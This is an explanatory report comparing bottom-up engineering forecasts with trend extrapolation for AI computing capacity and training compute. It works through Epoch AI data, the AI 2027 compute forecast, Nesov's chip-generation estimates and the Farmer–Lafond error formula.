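# Bottom-up engineering forecasts and trend extrapolation in AI: which has been better calibrated?

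## What is being compared, and what would good calibration look like?

Growth in the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models has driven much of the field's progress, so people who want to know where AI is heading often start by forecasting computing power. They have two main ways to do so. In a bottom-up forecast, they estimate separate components, such as how many specialized chips factories will make and how fast each chip will be, and combine them. In trend extrapolation, they extend the past growth rate of total computing power without modelling the components.

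How much trust each method deserves depends partly on how accurate its forecasts are and partly on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside their 90% ranges.

### One question, several answers

Both methods can forecast the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2027 from the same starting level. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or as much processing speed as 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The stock had tripled during that year, so roughly 13 million were new.

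The same article contains a quick component estimate. The largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiply 1.7 by 1.3, and each year's purchases bring about 2.2 times as much computing power as the last. (A more physical count would start further up the supply chain, with what Epoch AI lists as the critical inputs: processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins them.)

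For the trend, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. But the estimate depends on the start date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) uses only sales since 2024 and puts growth at about 2.5 times a year. Most of the difference comes from 2023, when new capacity grew roughly sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

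Applying each rate to the 13 million of 2025 gives three answers, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Basis of the forecast | Yearly growth in new capacity | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Total at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components (spending and price) | 2.2x | 29 | 63 | 112 |
| Trend since 2024 | 2.5x | 33 | 81 | 134 |
| Trend since 2022 | 3.3x | 43 | 142 | 205 |

The two trend answers differ by a factor of 1.5, while the component answer differs from the nearer one by a factor of 1.2, so the choice of window matters more here than the choice of method.

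### Why most forecasts are mixtures

The component estimate relies heavily on trends. Its 30% figure extrapolates a historical average, and its 70% figure comes from last year's growth in spending and the companies' guidance for the following year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise multiplies the growth rate of chip efficiency by the growth rate of chip production. This is close to standard practice. *Forecasting*, a teaching text on AI safety, advises readers to break a question into parts and then look for a historical pattern in each, such as hardware performance improving by roughly 1.35 times a year.

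A trend combines the changes in its components. If capacity *C* is the number of chips *N* times the speed per chip *s*, then ln *C* = ln *N* + ln *s*, so on a logarithmic scale the growth rates of the parts add up to the growth rate of the total. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of an Epoch AI study. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for performance per chip. The total can stay on trend while one part slows, provided another speeds up.

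In practice, the methods differ in how they take in new information. By autumn 2026 Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but Epoch AI noted that the company had not recognized any Rubin sales as of its fiscal quarter ending in July. A trend line fitted to past sales therefore includes no data on Rubin, while a component forecaster can add the new chips by hand but may misjudge how many will ship.

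Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. They write that models based on computing power require forecasters to state their assumptions, but find that the results are extremely sensitive to those assumptions. Extrapolation, they write, stays closer to observed data but cannot predict a break in the trend.

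### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's specified speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in a low-precision 8-bit format.

An H100-equivalent is the amount of chip capacity with the same rated speed as one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these capacity figures, uses the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. A million TPUv7s therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

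No chip sustains its theoretical maximum speed for long. Utilization is the share of that maximum that does useful work during training. At 40% utilization, an H100 delivers about 790 trillion useful FLOP/s, and 100,000 of them running for 100 days perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those 100 days are a model's final training run, this total is its training compute. The largest known run in an Epoch AI overview with data to the end of 2025 is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

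Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If developers can now get the same result with a third of the FLOP they needed in the base year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 1.5 × 10²⁷.

### Three targets that people confuse

A forecast about "AI compute" may concern the total capacity of the world's chips or the size of the largest training run. People also use such forecasts as a proxy for what AI models can do. These three things change at different rates.

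The world's AI chip capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown faster, at about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Training compute can grow faster than world capacity because no single developer uses all the chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was 10% to 15% of the capacity then running, and its supply was growing about fourfold a year.

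That gap cannot last forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Anyone who extends the growth of the largest developers far enough is therefore also implicitly forecasting total chip production.

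Similar numbers can also mislead. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. World chip sales have the same doubling time in the fit that starts in 2022, but the match supports neither figure, because one is for a single site and the other is for the whole market. Even growth in total capacity depends on the workload. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

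Capability is even harder to measure because it has no natural unit. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than the earlier trend would have predicted.

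Forecasting capabilities from chips takes an extra assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) observes that time horizons and the computing power used for research and development have both grown at constant rates. Its theoretical model assumes that the first growth rate is causally proportional to the second. This may be right, but the two trends alone cannot confirm it, because any two constant growth rates have a fixed ratio, whatever causes them. A forecaster could therefore predict chips accurately and still be badly wrong about capabilities. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predictions of when advanced AI will arrive as a weak one.

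### Accuracy, bias and calibration

Accuracy is how close a method's forecasts typically come to the actual outcomes. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, such as repeatedly forecasting too low. Calibration is whether outcomes fall within the ranges around the forecasts as often as they should. A method can have little bias and still be poorly calibrated.

A hypothetical forecaster has made six forecasts of different quantities. If we rescale every central estimate to 100 to make the forecasts comparable, each 90% range runs from 80 to 125.

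| Forecast | Outcome | Error factor | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.0 (forecast too high) | No |
| B | 67 | 1.5 (too high) | No |
| C | 90 | 1.1 (too high) | Yes |
| D | 111 | 1.1 (too low) | Yes |
| E | 150 | 1.5 (too low) | No |
| F | 200 | 2.0 (too low) | No |

The misses balance exactly, so there is no bias, and the typical error is a factor of 1.5. But only two of the six outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained about five, so the forecaster is clearly overconfident. Ranges from 50 to 200 would have contained all six without changing any central estimate. Conversely, a forecaster whose estimates are always 30% too low is biased, but may still be well calibrated if the ranges are wide enough. Very wide ranges are less useful, though. A range from one chip to a trillion would always contain the outcome, but it would be useless for planning a power station.

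Multiplying or dividing a forecast by its error factor gives the outcome. If *d* = ln(outcome ÷ forecast), the error factor is e^|*d*|. Across a set of forecasts, the average of *d* measures bias and the average of |*d*| measures accuracy.

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives a distorted measure of error for quantities that grow exponentially. In the invented set, outcome A is 50 below its forecast and outcome F is 100 above, although both forecasts were wrong by a factor of two. The six outcomes average 111, which would suggest a bias that does not exist. An error expressed as a factor can also be converted into time. Sales double in seven months if they grow 3.3 times a year, and in nine months if they grow 2.5 times a year. At those rates, a sales forecast that is off by a factor of two is about seven to nine months early or late, whatever the size of the market.

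### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of the two methods requires both forecasts to address the same target, be made on the same date, use only data available then, and give a range with a stated probability. The three answers for the end of 2027 meet none of these conditions.

The target is ambiguous because "capacity" can mean chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, depending on how long installation takes. The estimates also date from different times. The 3.3 rate uses data to January 2026, the component estimate appeared in May, and the 2.5 rate appeared in November. The 2.5 rate therefore drew on more sales figures and covered a shorter future period.

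The condition about data is the easiest to break by accident. Researchers often test a method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed. Epoch AI's quarterly Nvidia estimates go back to early 2022, but Epoch generated them all in January 2026. A hindcast "from 2023" that uses this series therefore relies on numbers that nobody had in 2023.

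The component estimate gave a range of two to three times a year, with no probability attached. The 3.3 rate has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that interval covers only uncertainty about the past growth rate, not the possibility that the rate will change. Used as a forecast range, it would put the 2027 total between about 150 and 290 million, which excludes both of the other answers.

Another difficulty is that the outcome is itself an estimate. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's sales database extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a modest miss may reflect measurement error more than forecast error.

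Few published AI forecasts meet all four conditions, and some of the most prominent cannot yet be checked against an outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, had been resolved. They add that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguely defined ones.

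Where outcomes exist, there are usually only a handful. A method whose 90% ranges catch the outcome only 70% of the time would still get five out of five independent forecasts right about one time in six. Outcomes are also seldom independent. Chip sales, data-centre construction and training runs all rose with the spending that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a forecaster who missed that surge missed all three, so five such outcomes can carry little more information than one. Forecasters also share networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues note, and many use Epoch AI's data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

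## How is a bottom-up forecast of AI computing power built?

Bottom-up forecasts of AI computing power mostly rest on two short formulas. One gives the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

The other gives the number of chips that a data centre can run:

number of chips = power capacity of the site ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling

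Both are identities, meaning they are true by definition, so a forecaster who uses them correctly can be wrong only if the numbers put into them are wrong.

### One training run, worked through both formulas

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on how long training runs can keep growing, estimates that xAI and OpenAI each used about 100,000 H100s in 2024 to train Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. Nesov assumes 40% utilization and three and a half months of training, which is about 9.2 million seconds. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so:

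100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9.2 million ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nesov gives the result as about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of number format matters more than the rounding. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the same chips could have done about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Comparing an estimate based on 8-bit speeds with one based on 16-bit speeds therefore introduces a twofold error, separate from any error in the forecast itself.

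To calculate power, Epoch AI starts with 1,275 watts of server power per H100 and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, which gives roughly 1,450 watts of IT power. Cooling and other building systems add another 30%, based on Epoch AI's estimates of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power across 96 AI data centres. Each H100 therefore needs about 1,890 watts, and 100,000 of them need 189 megawatts.

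The calculation can also start from a site's power capacity. A site with 189 megawatts can power about 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 189 megawatts covers only the IT equipment, the site can power 130,000 chips, and a run of the same length reaches 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Basing the estimate on average electricity use would make it too low, because Epoch AI finds that these data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity.

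Outsiders often start from power because it is easier to find out than the number of chips. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate the power and computing capacity of individual sites. It also used the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. How much computing capacity a given amount of power supports depends heavily on which chips are installed. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match 1,210 H100s. To estimate OpenAI's mix of chips, Epoch AI assumes that it follows Nvidia's sales.

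A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million for the same date, very close to the power method's estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

Romeo Dean's compute forecast, published in April 2025, covers the whole world. Dean wrote it to support AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

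The forecast starts with chip sales. Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and held about 60% of the market, which implies 2 million in total. The estimate for 2024 is 5 million. Adding an assumed 2 million from before 2023 and subtracting some for old chips going out of use gives a stock of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, rising to about 10 million by March 2025.

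Dean next forecasts that chip efficiency, meaning computing speed per unit of chip area, will grow 1.35-fold a year. He bases this on a historical trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubles every 2.3 years, which is about 1.35-fold growth a year. Dean then compares the trend with Nvidia's plans. Rubin, expected in wide use by 2027, would be six times as fast as the H100 on 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, about the same as growing 1.35-fold a year.

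The match is less reassuring than it looks because the trend measures speed per chip, while Dean applies it to speed per unit of area. Epoch AI's similar figure of 36% a year for 16-bit performance is also per chip. Measured per chip, a sixfold gain in three years is 1.8-fold a year, far above the trend. The Rubin estimate also contains a small error. Dean attributes Rubin's gain over the previous generation to a 1.2-fold larger chip, a 1.7-fold gain from better manufacturing and a 1.1-fold gain from other improvements, which multiply to 2.24, not the 2.4 in the forecast.

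To forecast the number of chips, Dean looks for what will limit production. Making the silicon itself should not be a bottleneck. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Even if output doubled every year until 2027, it would take up at most 48% of 2023 capacity (Dean writes about 40%), and TSMC was adding more.

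Advanced packaging is a tighter constraint. TSMC had reportedly expanded its capacity 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but planned to expand it only 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and reach 2-fold, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to manufacture. This gives 1.67, which Dean rounds to 1.65. Dean forecasts high-bandwidth memory the same way. Supply grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and the largest supplier, SK Hynix, projected 1.6-fold growth, but Dean again uses 2 ÷ 1.2. The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so both forecasts are very close to the companies' own figures.

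Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, or about 2.25-fold a year. Strictly speaking, this is the growth of yearly production. The total stock grows at the same rate only because production had already been growing about that fast. The main results are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
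| New capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock at end of year (millions) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power per H100-equivalent (watts) | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total power (gigawatts) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The efficiency figure for 2027 is higher than the 2.2 the trend would have given. Dean raised it because the AI 2027 scenario has AI systems helping to design chips by then, so about 5 million of the 100 million depend on that assumption.

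The last step is to estimate the leading developer's share, which Dean bases on OpenAI. Reports of OpenAI's costs suggested that it was renting around 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's stock. Dean expects the leader to hold 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. If the share grows 1.5-fold a year and the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, the leader's capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

The training formula then converts capacity into training compute. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumes that the world has 18 million H100-equivalents, and that the leader has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training. Over eight months at 30% utilization, those roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure in the forecast. At the 40% utilization Dean uses elsewhere, the run would be 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

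### Checking the arithmetic

Dean's headline forecast is a tenfold rise from March 2025 to December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Over those two and three-quarter years, growth of 2.25-fold a year would turn 10 million into 93 million, and reaching 100 million would take 2.31-fold a year. Elsewhere the forecast gives the period for the same rise as three years, which would need only 2.15-fold a year.

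The rise is 11.8-fold, or 2.27-fold a year, when measured from the 8.5 million at the end of 2024. It is 5.6-fold over two years, or 2.36-fold a year, when measured from the 18 million forecast for the end of 2025. These differences don't change the forecast much, but "tenfold" is hard to interpret without a start date. So is the projected 40-fold rise in the leading company's capacity, because growth of 3.4-fold a year gives 39-fold over three years but only 29-fold from March 2025.

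The power total seems to contain a bigger error. In 2027, 100 million H100-equivalents at 550 watts each would need 55 gigawatts, not 62. The numbers agree if 550 watts applies only to the chips added that year, since 60 million of them need 33 gigawatts and the chips already in use need 29. The same calculation roughly matches the totals for earlier years, once some older, less efficient chips are retired.

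The forecast's power figures are more doubtful than its arithmetic. Dean puts the H100's peak power at 1,000 watts, including its share of data centre power, compared with about 1,890 watts in Epoch AI's later figures. If every H100-equivalent in 2024 had needed the higher amount, the world total would have been 16 gigawatts instead of 9.

Dean also borrows a trend to project how watts per chip will fall. The assumed 1.26-fold yearly gain in energy efficiency matches Epoch AI's finding of a doubling every three years. But a forecaster could also cite Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which puts the gain for the best chips at 1.4-fold. Starting from 1,000 watts in 2024, the slower trend leads to 500 watts by 2027 and the faster one to about 360.

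The spending figures are hard to reconcile with the production estimate. To allocate the 2025 chips among buyers, Dean takes each company's announced investment, estimates the share going to AI servers and divides that amount by the cost per chip. Microsoft's $80 billion, for instance, becomes $56 billion for servers and 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The five largest American buyers together get 9.7 million. The production model puts the world total at only 11 million, which leaves 1.3 million for all other buyers, including all of China. By Dean's numbers, those other buyers got 1.75 million in 2024. Their purchases may have shrunk in a booming market, but it seems likelier that the production estimate was too low or the estimate of the five companies' purchases was too high.

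### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Past chip sales | 2 million H100-equivalents in 2023, 5 million in 2024 | Measured in part, from reported sales and estimated market shares |
| Peak speed of an H100 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Announced by Nvidia |
| Growth in chip efficiency | 1.35-fold a year | Extrapolated |
| Speed of Rubin | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Rumoured, then judged |
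| Extra efficiency in 2027 | 2.4 instead of 2.2 | Judged |
| Suppliers' plans for packaging and memory | 1.6-fold a year | Announced |
| Growth in packaging and memory used in the model | 2-fold a year | Judged |
| Cut for manufacturing difficulty | 1.2 | Judged |
| Large buyers' investment in 2025 | $30 billion to $100 billion each | Announced |
| Share of investment going to AI servers | 48% to 70% for four of the five | Judged |
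| Leading company's share of capacity | 5%, rising to 15–20% | Start estimated from reported costs, end judged |
| Growth in energy efficiency | 1.26-fold a year | Extrapolated |
| Fall in cost per H100-equivalent | About 1.4-fold a year | Extrapolated, then judged |
| Utilization | 30% to 40% | Judged |

The only measured input describes the past. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of the yearly growth in capacity comes from the extrapolated factor of 1.35, and most of the rest comes from two judgements about packaging and memory. Dean built the forecast bottom-up by choosing a number for each part, but fairly little of it comes from counting factories or orders.

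### Nesov's method: chip generations and single sites

Nesov avoids the world total altogether and looks at the largest training system that developers can build with each generation of chips:

| System | Chips | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Total peak FLOP/s | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
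| OpenAI's Abilene site, 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The inputs here also vary in quality. The number of chips behind GPT-4 comes from rumours and outside estimates that range from 20,000 to 25,000. The Abilene figure was a plan for a site still under construction in Texas. Forecasters can at least check such a plan against the site's power supply. At about 2,090 watts of IT power each, 450,000 Blackwell chips need 0.94 gigawatts, or 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. They can't check a rumour about a finished training run this way unless they know where it took place.

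From 2022 to 2026 the total speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. The increase comes in jumps, first 14-fold and then 11-fold, as each new generation of chips fills a new site. A smooth curve like Dean's gives a figure for every month, even those when the leading company would be waiting for its next data centre.

There were no sites to count beyond 2026, so Nesov extrapolates the trend in costs and checks whether developers could afford the result. The 2024 system cost $4 billion to $5 billion and the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so costs were growing 2.35-fold a year. Extending that growth gives $140 billion for a system in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks probably cannot happen unless AI becomes far more capable first. Once developers can no longer raise their spending, training systems would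 grow only as fast as computing power per dollar improves, about 1.4-fold a year. They would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

The two methods agree closely on the near future. A comment below the essay compares AI 2027's three growth factors, which multiply to about 3.4-fold a year (1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5), with Nesov's estimate of 3.55-fold. Both methods also give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run, although Dean forecasts that the run will finish in February 2026, and Nesov's site would not have all its chips until some time that year. The agreement is some evidence for the estimates because one calculation starts from factories and the other from buildings, but they are not fully independent, since both take the pace of chip improvement largely from Nvidia and Epoch AI.

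### Bottlenecks, what-ifs and repairs

Unlike a trend line, a component model can include a bottleneck that has not yet taken effect. Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, total growth drops from about 2.2-fold to 1.7-fold. Dean gives a reason and a date for the slowdown, so people who follow the chip industry can dispute both.

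Separate parts also let a forecaster test different assumptions. If TSMC and the memory makers meet their plans for a 1.6-fold increase and lose nothing further to manufacturing difficulty, growth is 2.16-fold a year and the stock reaches 83 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the same plans but the cut for difficulty still applied, the total is 50 million. If they instead double output every year without that loss, it is 154 million. Reasonable choices for two estimates can therefore change the result by a factor of three. Dean's forecast is near the middle, but it doesn't include a range to show this uncertainty.

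The compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reuses AI 2027's calculation and adds a bottleneck in extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, had projected 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The Europe 2031 forecast is about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

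The forecast is then checked against the supply of chipmaking machines. About 700 of them should exist by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips over the period. The world already had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the forecast requires AI to take roughly two-fifths of what the machines can make. Another scenario triples Europe's share of the world's capacity to 15%. In the model, the world total stays the same because chip factories are already running close to their limit, and most of Europe's gain comes out of the American share.

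Each input can also be corrected separately. Nvidia published more details about Rubin in March 2025, too late for Dean to include them, but anyone can replace the Rubin entry without changing the packaging estimate. Nesov's slowdown can be updated in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If that rate held and applied to whole data centres, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years instead of 22 or 23.

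Splitting a forecast into parts also helps show why two people disagree. The commenter who compares the two methods accepts that growth will slow after 2028, but estimates a 2.8-fold slowdown, while Nesov estimates 3.7-fold. The commenter assumes that production would still grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, and suggests that Nesov leaves out a fall in chip makers' profit margins once demand weakens. Nesov replies that these margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost. Removing them entirely would save 2.8 years out of 22.5, so most of the disagreement must come from something else.

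## How does trend extrapolation work, and how wrong should it expect to be?

Trend extrapolation needs only a series of past values, much less information than a component model needs. Because it has so few inputs, a short formula can give the expected size of its errors, provided the growth rate stays the same.

### Fitting a line to the logarithm

If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a graph of the logarithm against time is a straight line. Real data scatter around the line. The usual approach is to write *yₜ* for the natural logarithm of the quantity in year *t* and fit

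*yₜ* = *a* + *μt* + error

by choosing the *a* and *μ* that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The slope *μ* gives the yearly growth factor, e^*μ*, and the doubling time, ln 2 ÷ *μ* years. For example, Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year corresponds to a slope of 1.61 and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

Extending the fitted line assumes that every departure from it is temporary. Suppose a company sells 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 160 thousand chips in six successive years. The fitted line grows 1.81-fold a year and reaches 223 thousand in the sixth year, above the actual 160 thousand. It gives 403 thousand for the seventh year, so sales would have to rise 2.5-fold in one year to return to the line.

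### Starting from the latest value

In a random walk with drift, by contrast, the company never makes up for the flat year:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

Each value is the previous one plus average growth *μ* and a random shock *nₜ*. A shock is permanent because every later value includes it. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change once for each year ahead. In the example, sales grew 16-fold over five years, or 1.74-fold a year, so the forecast for the next year is 279 thousand.

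Which forecast is better depends on why sales were flat. Sales will catch up to the line if a large shipment slipped from December to January, but not if the company cancelled a factory. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested both approaches on technology costs and found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

One weakness of the random walk is that its growth rate depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out when the forecaster averages the yearly changes. *Introduction to Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this "drift method" as drawing a line through those two points. An unusually high last value therefore raises both the forecast's starting point and its growth rate.

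### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *σ*. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured in logarithms, is approximately

*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds *σ*² to the expected squared error, so *τ* years add *σ*²*τ*. Even a forecaster who knew the true growth rate would face this error.

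The second term comes from misjudging the growth rate. An average of *m* changes has an expected squared error of *σ*²/*m*. The same error recurs in every future year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its square is *τ*² times as large. This term is smaller than the first until *τ* equals *m*, when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

With *σ* = 0.3, growth in a typical year differs from its average by a factor of about 1.35. That is between the values that Farmer and Lafond found for the prices of transistors (0.24) and of DRAM memory chips (0.38). For ten past changes and a forecast five years ahead:

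0.3² × (5 + 5²/10) = 0.09 × 7.5 = 0.675

The square root is 0.82, and e^0.82 is about 2.3, so a typical error is a factor of 2.3. Roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the forecast.

A 90% range has to be wider. If the forecaster knew *σ* exactly, the range would extend by a factor of 3.9 in each direction. But the forecaster has to estimate *σ* from the same ten changes, and accounting for this with Student's *t* distribution instead of the normal raises the factor to 4.5. The 90% range for a forecast of 100 is then about 22 to 450.

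The formula also assumes that shocks are independent from year to year. Farmer and Lafond found that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so shocks cancel out less than they would by chance. They model this autocorrelation by letting part of each shock carry over. The shock in year *t* becomes *vₜ* + *θvₜ₋₁*, where *v* is fresh noise and *θ* is the share of the previous year's noise that carries over. If *σ* is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the expected squared error becomes

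*σ*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [(1 + *θ*² + 2*θ*(*m* − 1)/*m*)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) − 2*θ*]

Their preferred value of *θ* is 0.63. With *σ* = 0.3 and *m* = 10, the correction hardly matters one year ahead but is substantial after five:

| Years ahead | Squared error from future shocks | Squared error from the growth rate | Typical error factor | With autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
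| 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors in their hindcasts. When they estimated *θ* from each technology's own history and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model, such as its failure to account for changes in growth rates. They acknowledge that some of their technologies went through such changes, and the errors they matched include the ones that resulted. A forecaster who uses 0.63 is allowing for changes of the size and frequency that were normal in those technologies, but not for larger ones.

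### "AI and compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (16 May 2018) shows how much can go wrong that the formula doesn't account for. It charts the training compute of 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Over that period, training compute grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

OpenAI also describes this growth as roughly tenfold a year, although a 3.4-month doubling time implies 11.5-fold. The rounding is harmless in a description of the past, but it matters in a forecast. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by 100,000, while 11.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 200,000.

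In the post, OpenAI gives no forecast for a particular date and no range. It warns that past trends cannot show how long this one will last, but considers it a mistake to be confident that the trend will stop in the short term. It thinks the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive.

The post also contains information that can be used for a bottom-up check. Growth had come mostly from developers paying for more chips to use in parallel, and the largest runs already used hardware that cost millions of dollars. If the chips for one run initially cost $5 million and computing power per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year, developers would have had to spend 8.2 times as much each year to sustain 11.5-fold annual growth with runs of the same length. After five years, a single system would have cost nearly $190 billion. Less than two months after the post, Carey (2018)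 argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

By 2021 the largest training runs had fallen far behind the trend. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of compute in the three years after 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have taken about 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

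The factor of 100 is consistent with the missed doublings if the record holder in 2018 was about five times above the fitted line. Ten missed doublings are a factor of about 1,000, and one actual doubling would reduce the gap only to 500. A forecaster who started from the latest record would then have overshot by five times as much as one who extended the line.

In January 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still used OpenAI's growth rate as its starting point, but concluded that the rate could not last long and that growth might already have begun to slow.

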